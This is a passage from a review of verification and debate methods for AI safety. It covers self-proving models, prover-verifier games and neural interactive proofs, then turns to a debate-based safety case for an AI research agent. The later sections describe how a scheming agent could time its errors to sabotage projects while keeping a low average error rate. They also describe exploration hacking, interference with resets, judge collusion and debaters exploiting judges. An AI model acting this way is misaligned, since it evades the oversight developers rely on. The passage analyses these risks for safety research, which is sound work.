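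They therefore replace completeness with an average. Let μ be a probability distribution over questions, and let P_θ be a model with parameters θ that first gives an answer and then replies to the verifier's queries about it. The model's verifiability is

ver(θ) = P[V accepts the answer that P_θ gives to x], with x drawn from μ.

A model is β-self-proving if its verifiability is at least β. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, the model must answer at least a fraction β − s of the questions correctly. A user can also run the verifier on the one answer she cares about, so she doesn't have to rely on this average.

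Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. The model receives two numbers up to 10,000, such as 84 and 30, and gives their greatest common divisor, here 6. As proof, it also gives the multipliers −1 and 3, for which 84 · (−1) + 30 · 3 = 6. The verifier checks that the equation holds and that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left side of the equation, so it divides 6 and can't be larger. Wrong answers always fail one of the checks, so the soundness error is zero. For example, 12 fails because it doesn't divide 30, and 3 fails because the left side is a multiple of 6 whatever the multipliers are.

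The network was small, with 6.3 million parameters. It was right 99.8% of the time when trained only to answer, but it gave no proofs. The table shows the results after it also learned to prove its answers. The last column follows from the other two because every accepted answer is right.

| Training method | Right | Proved | Right answers among those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% | 97% |
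| The same, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% | 95% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% | 65% |

The first model is nearly always right but fails to prove about 40% of its answers, so a rejection by the verifier is very weak evidence that the answer is wrong. Measuring accuracy alone would not reveal these failures, and soundness does not prevent them.

Transcript learning trains the model to imitate conversations that the verifier accepted. If an efficient honest prover exists, the developer can run it to produce these conversations. Otherwise, the developer can sometimes work backwards. For example, the developer can get a large prime p with the factors of p − 1 by choosing the factors first and testing whether their product plus one is prime. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained on such examples may learn patterns in how people constructed them instead of a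 general skill.

In the second method, reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model interacts with the verifier, and training reinforces only the conversations that the verifier accepts. A model that never convinces the verifier learns nothing this way, so Amit and colleagues begin with transcript learning. Their starting model could prove fewer than half of its answers, and raising that share to 78% or 79% (the paper gives both figures) took four million iterations.

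Models trained on annotated transcripts learned much faster, reaching 96% in 100,000 iterations. These transcripts include the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to calculate the multipliers. The models also proved answers that take the algorithm more steps than the annotations showed, so they did more than copy those steps.

The theoretical guarantees for training are weaker than those for the verifier. Amit and colleagues prove that transcript learning converges if the model's chance of reproducing an honest transcript is a concave function of its parameters, a condition neural networks don't generally satisfy. They leave open whether learning from verifier feedback converges. In their example, the verifier could easily find the answer alone, so the result shows that a network can learn to prove things but not that the proofs save any work. Each skill needs its own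 verifier and, with these methods, its own model.

Amit and colleagues describe the widely used technique of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as an implementation of their second method. But using a checker to calculate rewards doesn't by itself protect users, who need a sound checker they can run on new answers. A checker that compares each answer with a stored solution can't check answers to a question nobody has solved.

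### Verifiers that learn

Nobody can write a sound verifier for most questions about contracts or research plans, so some researchers train the verifier as well as the prover. Zhang and colleagues distinguish guarantees that limit false acceptance for every prover from guarantees that limit average error. A hand-written verifier can provide the first kind, but the soundness of a learned verifier depends on what it learned.

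*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt at an honesty guarantee for trained models. In its game, the verifier earns reward for answering correctly, while the prover earns reward whenever the verifier answers yes, even if that answer is wrong. The paper compares eight versions of the game, which differ in who commits to a strategy first and when the players see the question. Reaching an equilibrium guarantees a complete and sound protocol in only two versions, and in both the verifier commits first, before seeing the question.

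The other versions fail. If the verifier sees the question before choosing a strategy, it can choose "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right, and ignore the prover. If both players choose at the same time, a sound protocol is an equilibrium, but so is one in which the verifier always ignores the prover.

If the prover commits first, it does best by sending messages that reveal nothing. Suppose half of all claims are true, and the prover's loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the verifier assigns to yes. With uninformative messages, the verifier always assigns 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the messages lead the verifier to assign 90% for half of the claims and 10% for the rest, the average loss rises to 1.20. Prover-estimator debate avoids this problem, even though its prover, Alice, also commits first, because its rules reward her for being right.

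In the main experiment, each image contained one small plus sign, either red or blue. The prover saw the whole image and always argued for the same colour. It sent coordinates to the verifier, which could examine only part of the image. When the plus was the colour the prover argued for, the prover learned to send the plus sign's position. Otherwise, it sent the position of the most convincing patch it could find. The prover was therefore never honest in the ordinary sense, and the protocol worked because the verifier learned to check what the prover sent.

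Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. The verifier still accepted every true claim and no false ones. When they optimised the messages directly, precision, the share of accepted claims that were true, fell only to 0.99. A verifier that had trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim under the same attacks. (The paper mostly describes this result as zero precision, but the table captions call the measure specificity, the share of false claims rejected. Only specificity fits, since this verifier also accepted every true claim.)

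This is a good test of learned soundness, because a verifier can score well in training just by recognising habits of the prover it trained with. But passing it shows only that a particular search found few successful lies. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that hard-to-find false proofs may remain, and that a system deployed before it reaches equilibrium could behave unexpectedly.

### Neural interactive proofs

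Hammond and Adam-Day show that the link between equilibria and valid proofs in Anil and colleagues' game depends on restricting the players' strategies. They restore it by changing the loss. Their verifier minimises

(highest error rate on any true claim) + (highest error rate on any false claim),

while the prover tries to lower the first term and raise the second. If a problem has any valid proof system, the approximate equilibria where the verifier commits first are exactly the valid systems.

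Soundness must hold on every input, but ordinary training only minimises average loss, which is a much weaker requirement. A verifier that is always wrong on the same 1% of inputs has a low average loss but is not sound, because a prover with a false claim from that 1% succeeds every time. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest adding an adversary that searches for bad inputs, and they state conditions under which minimising average loss would be enough. Their experiments use simpler methods than their theory recommends.

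They compared the following protocols. NEXP is the class of problems whose true claims have certificates that may be exponentially long.

| Protocol | Provers | Rounds | Problems it can settle in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues' game | 1 | 2 | NP |
| Debate | 2, competing | many | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | 1 | many | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof with two provers | 2, with the same aim | many | NEXP |

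The first task was to decide whether two graphs of about ten points were isomorphic. With one prover and many rounds, the verifier learned to classify nearly all valid cases correctly, while the other protocols brought no improvement. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this to a simple strategy in which the verifier picks a point in one graph and asks the prover for a similar point in the other. The verifier can't ask anything in Anil and colleagues' game, and the strategy is harder to learn with two provers, although that protocol is the strongest in theory.

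The second task was to check computer programs. For each programming problem, the researchers took two correct solutions and had a language model insert a subtle bug into one of them, with a median change of seven characters. The prover was GPT-4o and the verifier was the weaker GPT-4o-mini, both models from 2024. After eight rounds of training, the two kinds of neural interactive proof improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. All the protocols brought some improvement.

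Part of this advantage may come from the training method, which kept only conversations in which the verifier had guessed correctly. This made the lone verifier and the debate judge accept less and less often. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the verifier's guesses with the right answers, the lone verifier became much more accurate. This also reduced worst-case failures in every protocol, and debate did particularly well.

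One experiment estimated worst-case performance by running each test case ten times and counting the cases where the verifier was wrong every time. This method misses many serious weaknesses. If a verifier is wrong 90% of the time on some input, the probability that it is wrong in all ten runs is only 35%. The method also covers only the programs in the test set, whereas soundness must hold for every program.

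*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes one way to learn a verifier that never accepts a faulty argument. The learner starts with a finite list of candidate verifiers, one of which is correct, and sees examples of correct arguments. It discards every candidate that rejects any of these arguments, then accepts a new argument only if all the remaining candidates accept it. The correct candidate is never discarded, and it rejects every faulty argument, so the learner does too.

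However, the learned verifier may reject sound arguments until it has processed enough examples. The number of examples proven to be enough grows in proportion to the number of candidates. A network with only 100 yes-or-no parameters gives 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, so the result is impractical for language models.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) takes a more practical approach by training a model to find errors in mathematical proofs. A second check, called meta-verification, tests whether the reported errors are real. The proof generator then learns to find and fix problems in its own work before submitting it. As the generator improves, the developers spend more computing power on verification, which lets them label harder proofs without human help. They report strong results on competition mathematics.

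Training a model to admit its own errors encourages something close to everyday honesty. However, the learned verifier determines what counts as an error, and later rounds of training use labels the system produced. If the verifier consistently misses one kind of mistake, training gives the generator no incentive to avoid or report it. A formal proof checker doesn't have this weakness, but it can only check proofs written in a formal language.

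### Honesty as an assigned role

In debate experiments, researchers often assign roles to decide which debater counts as honest. Khan and colleagues (2024) gave one debater the right answer to defend and the other a wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained a prover to be either "helpful", giving correct solutions, or "sneaky", giving convincing but wrong ones. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, the helpful prover became more accurate during training, and the verifier became harder to fool.

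These designs can test whether the debater assigned to the right answer has an advantage. If the judge picks the right answer in 80% of debates, that debater wins four times as often as its opponent. This supports the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for those questions and that judge. The advantage is easy to measure if the experimenter knows the right answers.

These guarantees can't establish that either debater is honest in any sense that involves belief or choice. The debater assigned the right answer may believe it is wrong and may support it with false statements. The sneaky prover does what its training rewards. Swapping the assignments would make an honest model count as dishonest without changing what it knows.

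The results are still relevant to what a model would do if it could choose its side. Suppose a model can tell which of two answers is right 70% of the time, and the judge favours the right answer 80% of the time, independently of the model's mistakes. If the model argues for the answer it believes, it wins with probability 0.7 · 0.8 + 0.3 · 0.2 = 62%. If it argues for the other, it wins only 38% of the time. The reward therefore favours sincerity on average. But if the model can recognise a kind of question that the judge usually gets wrong, it does better by lying on those questions, and an overall figure of 80% would not reveal this. Hammond and Adam-Day note that they did not test protocols that let provers choose what to argue for.

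Training debaters this way also has a drawback. Hammond and Adam-Day note that prover-verifier training depends on teaching a powerful model to mislead a weaker one at least some of the time. A developer who wants an honest model may therefore have to train a model to deceive well in the process.

The evidence on whether debate makes judges more accurate is mixed. Hammond and Adam-Day summarise a 2024 study by Kenton and others, in which debate gave better results than a single adviser with an assigned side, but only limited gains over the judge alone. Those debaters had no special training. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters in the same year, and found that the training made judges more accurate in debates but not with a single adviser. Buhl and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the debaters have information the judge lacks, but that this benefit had not carried over to settings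 where they have little or no such advantage.

More recent work trains models through debate. Carro and colleagues report that Wells and others (2026) improved mathematical reasoning by training debaters with a weaker AI judge, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, debate-trained models became less prone to such exploitation than models given ordinary training with an AI judge. The paper leaves effects on scheming and deception to future work. These experiments show how debate training affects answers and judges, but they provide little evidence about whether the resulting model is honest when nobody is judging. There is even less evidence for prover-estimator debate, since Guan and Hou's small trial did not train the estimator on the protocol's own rewards.

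### From an equilibrium to a trained model

Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would have to show to turn a theorem about debate into an argument that a particular system is safe. Such an argument, with its supporting evidence, is called a safety case. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, for example 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developer resets the data centre. The argument has four steps:

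1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. While the system is in use, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A system with error rate ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Buhl and colleagues define honesty here as giving correct answers. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team uses the word differently in a 2025 post about its research agenda, where it writes that an AI researcher "could be honest but wrong". The safety case needs the stricter definition, because a sincere mistake in a safety experiment can do as much harm as a lie.

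For the first step, the developer needs a proof that suitable debaters exist, with the estimator using only a polynomial factor more computation than the prover. The developer can also check that further training no longer brings much improvement. This suggests that training has converged, but not that it has reached the global equilibrium, for which Buhl and colleagues offer only weak evidence. Equilibria are quick to compute for games small enough to write out as tables, but a debate between language models is too large for that.

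The most serious gap in this step is exploration hacking, the deliberate avoidance of high-reward strategies. Buhl and colleagues think this is the main way training could go wrong, but they say this view is mostly a hunch. One check they suggest compares the new model with an older one that the developer mostly trusts. Suppose the new model earns an average reward of 0.6, while the best of 64 attempts by the older model earns 0.7. A capable new model should have been able to find the older model's strategy too, so the difference is a warning sign. But if there is no difference, both models may have missed the same high-reward strategy.

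The second step uses the debate theorem. The questions are too hard for anyone to check the system's answers against the truth directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare them with those of a hypothetical process M, which expands every argument and counterargument and has a judge consider every branch. The developer has to show that equilibrium play gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true even after small disturbances.

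If its conditions on provability and stability hold, the prover-estimator debate theorem supports the first half of this claim. The evidence for the second half is much weaker. Some knowledge, such as a good researcher's sense of which experiments are promising, may be hard to break down into arguments. Some false claims may also go undetected when a word changes meaning during a debate, because prover-estimator debate has no equivalent of cross-examination.

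The judge in this plan is usually a model that simulates human judgement, so the developer has to limit the simulation's errors as well as people's own. The developer also has to consider that the judge might misrepresent human views on purpose, perhaps by colluding with the system in training. Buhl and colleagues would use tests to argue that the judge is incapable of such deception, but they doubt this argument will work for very capable judges.

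In the third step, the developer keeps training the system while it is in use. Every action goes through a debate, and the system is retrained on the results after every k actions. Retraining applies the same pressure towards correct answers as before, but too late to prevent harm from actions already taken. The argument therefore requires a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions can do only limited damage.

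Let D be the greatest loss that any one decision can cause and T the number of decisions. Leaving out constant factors, Buhl and colleagues suggest that the total loss compared with an aligned system could be limited to

D · (k√T + ε′T).

The first term covers errors that further training corrects, and the second covers errors that remain at equilibrium. If k is 10 and ε′ is 1%, the first term is ten times the second after 10,000 decisions, and the two are equal after a million. After that, the second term is larger, so more frequent retraining helps less and less.

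### Failures that a model could choose

In the fourth step, the developer estimates how many bad actions it would take to cause serious harm, for example by sabotaging a research project with false data, and argues that the agent won't take that many in one session. Buhl and colleagues assume that each error does as much harm as possible. This is a cautious assumption about the content of the errors, but the developer also has to consider when they occur.

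The UK AI Security Institute's team warns that standard learning theory treats a trained model's remaining errors as randomly distributed, whereas in the worst case a capable model "could strategically control the failures".

For example, suppose the agent takes 200 actions per session, has an error rate of 1%, and needs five bad actions in the same session to sabotage a project. That makes two errors per session on average. If errors occur independently, about 5% of sessions contain five or more. But an agent that chose when to make its errors could behave perfectly in 60% of sessions and take five bad actions in each of the rest. Its average error rate would still be 1%, and it would sabotage 40% of its projects.

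Both agents make the same number of mistakes, so an average payoff doesn't favor either pattern. To ensure that at most one session in a thousand contains five bad actions, however the agent arranges them, the developer needs an error rate of at most 0.0025%. For prover-estimator debate, an error rate that low would require an extremely precise equilibrium and a much more powerful estimator.

One reply is that a model would have to avoid detection throughout training to arrange its errors this way, and that a model with so few errors probably has no such plan. Buhl and colleagues make the related point that a proven limit on errors should in practice raise our confidence that the system is not seriously misaligned. They also think people may be less likely to miss severe errors than minor ones. Both expectations are reasonable, but neither follows from the theorem. A reply in the comments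 on the team's post suggests that learning theory might help us understand the remaining errors.

Resetting the data centre is meant to stop the agent from spreading a plan over several sessions. It does not address errors within one session, and it fails if the agent can interfere with the reset. Buhl and colleagues mention that separate copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating because they reason alike.

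For a stricter check of an AI agent's finished paper, the developer trains a copy of the model to debate questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims, and uses the paper only if it passes n debates in a row. If each debate independently has a 1% chance of missing a problem, the chance that three debates all miss it is one in a million. But if the debates always miss the same 1% of false papers, repeating them doesn't reduce the risk, and a scheming agent would try to write those papers. Papers that mislead without stating anything false may also pass.

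A sound verifier that runs on every answer would avoid the problem, because it rejects wrong answers no matter when the model gives them. Self-proving models offer this protection for tasks with a hand-written verifier. For questions that need human judgement, the protocol of Li and colleagues comes closest, since repeated debates can catch a false answer to any single question with high probability. However, the protocol works only for arguments of low sensitivity, requires a reliable judge, and would need many debates before each action the agent takes.

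None of the four steps is enough when one mistake could be catastrophic, because the developer can't wait for retraining to correct it. In these settings, Buhl and colleagues hope to debate candidate actions before the system acts, and to reduce the risk further by generating many candidates. They expect this to help with the third step but not to fully fix the fourth.
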